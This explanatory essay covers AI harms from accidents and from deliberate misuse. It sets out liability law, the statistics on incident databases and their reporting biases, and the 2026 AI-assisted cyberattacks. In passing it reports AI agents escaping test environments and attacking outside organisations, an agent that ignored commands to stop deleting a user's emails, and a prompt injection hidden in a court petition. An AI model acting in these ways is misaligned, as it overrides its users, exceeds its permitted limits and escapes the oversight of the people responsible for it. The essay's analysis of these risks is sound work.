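Under English law, the crime of perverting the course of justice requires intent, but gross misconduct, a breach of professional standards serious enough to justify dismissal, can occur without any wish to deceive.

A civil claim for negligence does not require intent either. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused foreseeable damage. If a company's AI-written web page lets customers open one another's invoices, a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have tested for that before putting the page online, even if the company meant no harm. As evidence of flaws in AI-written code accumulates, companies find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen one.

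Negligence is harder to establish if an attacker used the flaw. English courts are generally reluctant to hold a defendant liable for what a stranger chose to do, unless, for example, the defendant created the danger or took on responsibility for protecting the victim.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The manufacturer is just as liable to the victim if a hacker exploited the defect. The directive is therefore more favourable than negligence law to victims of an exploited weakness.

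However, it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It would usually not compensate someone held overnight in a police cell because of a false AI-written report, unless they suffered a recognised injury. It also would not cover a company's lost sales.

The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, and a breach does not always require intent. The ban on manipulative AI, for instance, covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour, provided the other conditions are met, so a developer cannot avoid it just by showing that the distortion was accidental. Intent matters more when an authority sets a fine, because the authority must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

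Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include several used in policing, must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. The definition is a closer fit for an officer who relies on a drafting tool to make decisions than for a criminal.

The Act has large gaps for security work. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not bind British police forces. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that classifies reported AI incidents, estimates that 5% of them would fall under the Act's bans and 26% under its high-risk category, which leaves about seven in ten under neither.

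Regulators also respond to unintended harms. According to the OECD monitor, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 over AI agents that had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations.

### Incident counts by intent

Figures on intent come mainly from work at MIT. The March 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. It classes 35% of them as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the rest are unclear. The even split reflects which risks researchers thought worth listing, not what has happened. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

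The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual events and had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tags about half of the database's incidents as intentional. That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share tagged as a lack of capability or robustness fell.

Most incidents in the database have little to do with language models in security work. The largest category is malicious actors, and the vast majority of incidents in that category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents.

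The OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Its entries give the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but not the intent, so the monitor offers no comparable split between unintended harm and deliberate misuse. The total also includes warnings about harms that have not happened. Entries dated 5 December include one about a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6 and another that mentions Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot.

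The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also uses "intentional" to cover more than misuse. It defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". By this definition, job losses are intentional if an employer expects them when replacing staff with AI, even if they are not the purpose. It also has no separate category for exploited weaknesses.

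The database's own summaries show that incidents are hard to sort by intent. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by theme, not intent. Scams, influence operations and sexual images, which are mostly deliberate, make up 64 (43%). Errors in formal records and accidents involving robots and vehicles, which are mostly unintended, make up 37 (25%). But the influence group includes a case in which the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister as fake, which looks like an ordinary error.

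A group of 11 incidents involving agents and cybersecurity includes all three classes of harm. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop. In another, someone hid a prompt injection in a Brazilian court petition, and in a third, an attacker used a language model to run a ransomware attack.

### Why these counts are not frequencies

Suppose AI causes 1,000 accidents and helps with 100 attacks in one year. If journalists report 1% of the accidents and 10% of the attacks, a database of reported incidents will contain ten of each, even though accidents were ten times as common. If the reporting rates were reversed, a year with 100 accidents and 1,000 attacks would also produce ten reports of each.

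The reporting rates for unintended harms and deliberate misuse are unknown, but both are probably low. The invented match in the West Midlands report came to light only because the ban on fans caused a political row, and most police reports get no such attention. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its own model had sent. Attackers have good reason to hide, and their victims may not know that the attackers used AI, or even that an attack took place.

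Editors also influence the totals. Atherton says the latest batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because he searched local coverage there after reading about manipulated media around an election. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency. Press attention also changes over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some and shrinking for others.

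The falling share of capability failures also calls for caution, because it depends on how many other incidents are recorded. If a database records 40 failures among 100 incidents one year and 80 among 300 the next, the share of failures drops from 40% to 27% while their number doubles. A wave of deepfake scams could therefore explain the falling share even if models had not become more reliable.

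Total reports have grown. Booth (2026) writes in *TIME* that they rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The security company RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and argues that even the 2025 figure is an undercount. But the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both trends are possible if coverage of AI in general has grown faster than coverage of its failures.

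### Misuse in autumn 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI, but it left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It also concluded that existing techniques reduce malfunctions, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. The evidence on cyberattacks has since become more worrying.

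On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model carry out many steps of a break-in by itself. Security teams originally designed these frameworks to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

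The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of suspicious activity. They work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. Companies reported 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The total number of people affected since April is about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because it counts many people more than once.

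The commission's table does not record whether attackers used AI, though Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many did. The numbers are preliminary, and a company and its contractor may both report the same breach, so an attack on one large supplier could produce a cluster of reports. The table also leaves out breaches at banks, telecoms companies and public bodies, which lowers the total. Double reporting would have to become much more common to explain a fivefold rise on its own, so most of the increase is probably real, but AI's share of it is unknown.

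On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI calls the technology "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The FBI named no victims or culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but did not say how many.

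### Which deserves more attention?

People who put catastrophic misuse first emphasise severity, because one engineered epidemic could do more harm than all faulty police reports combined. The OECD monitor reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, warned in December 2026 of catastrophic risks from AI, including faster weapons development and cyberattacks. According to the 2026 safety report, several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

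Nothing in the autumn's attacks came close to that scale, and the NCSC says the tools gave typical attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of four years without one. There is therefore still a case for preparing, though the evidence cannot show how large the danger is. Severe harm could also be unintended, for example if a summary wrongly made an attack look certain and so contributed to a war.

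The case for putting unintended harms ahead of deliberate misuse depends on how often they occur. Far more people use large language models for honest work than for crime. The evidence on frequency is also better, because researchers have measured error rates in published code and in threat intelligence.

The evidence of damage is much weaker. An officer caught the false threat in the Australian draft during a test, a spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip, and Lemkin recovered his data. Such cases may make the problem look milder than it is, because errors that nobody notices go unreported. But on this evidence, nobody can yet show that everyday errors do more total harm than misuse.

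A third view is that unintended harms and deliberate misuse can't be cleanly separated, because attackers depend on accidental flaws. The NCSC comes close to this view. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving these weaknesses in place. The FBI similarly describes attackers chaining together several minor misconfigurations to gain control of a system.

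An accidental flaw is more likely to lead to a breach when attackers can find it faster. Suppose a flaw stays open for 100 days. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, the chance that they find it before it is repaired is about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If AI tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the total rises to 87%. Insecure AI-written code may therefore do more damage in 2027 than the same code would have done in 2024.

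That link is plausible but unproven. The weaknesses that British officials describe are longstanding, so people probably wrote most of the faulty code or configured the systems badly. Nobody has published a count of the exploited flaws that came from a language model.

The boundary between unintended harm and deliberate misuse is also clearer outside computer security. The scams that dominate the AI Incident Database exploit people's trust and don't require a software flaw, and neither does forging police evidence. A company that fixes its login page protects itself against both its own mistakes and other people's attacks, but no such fix would stop an officer who wanted to plant a false statement.
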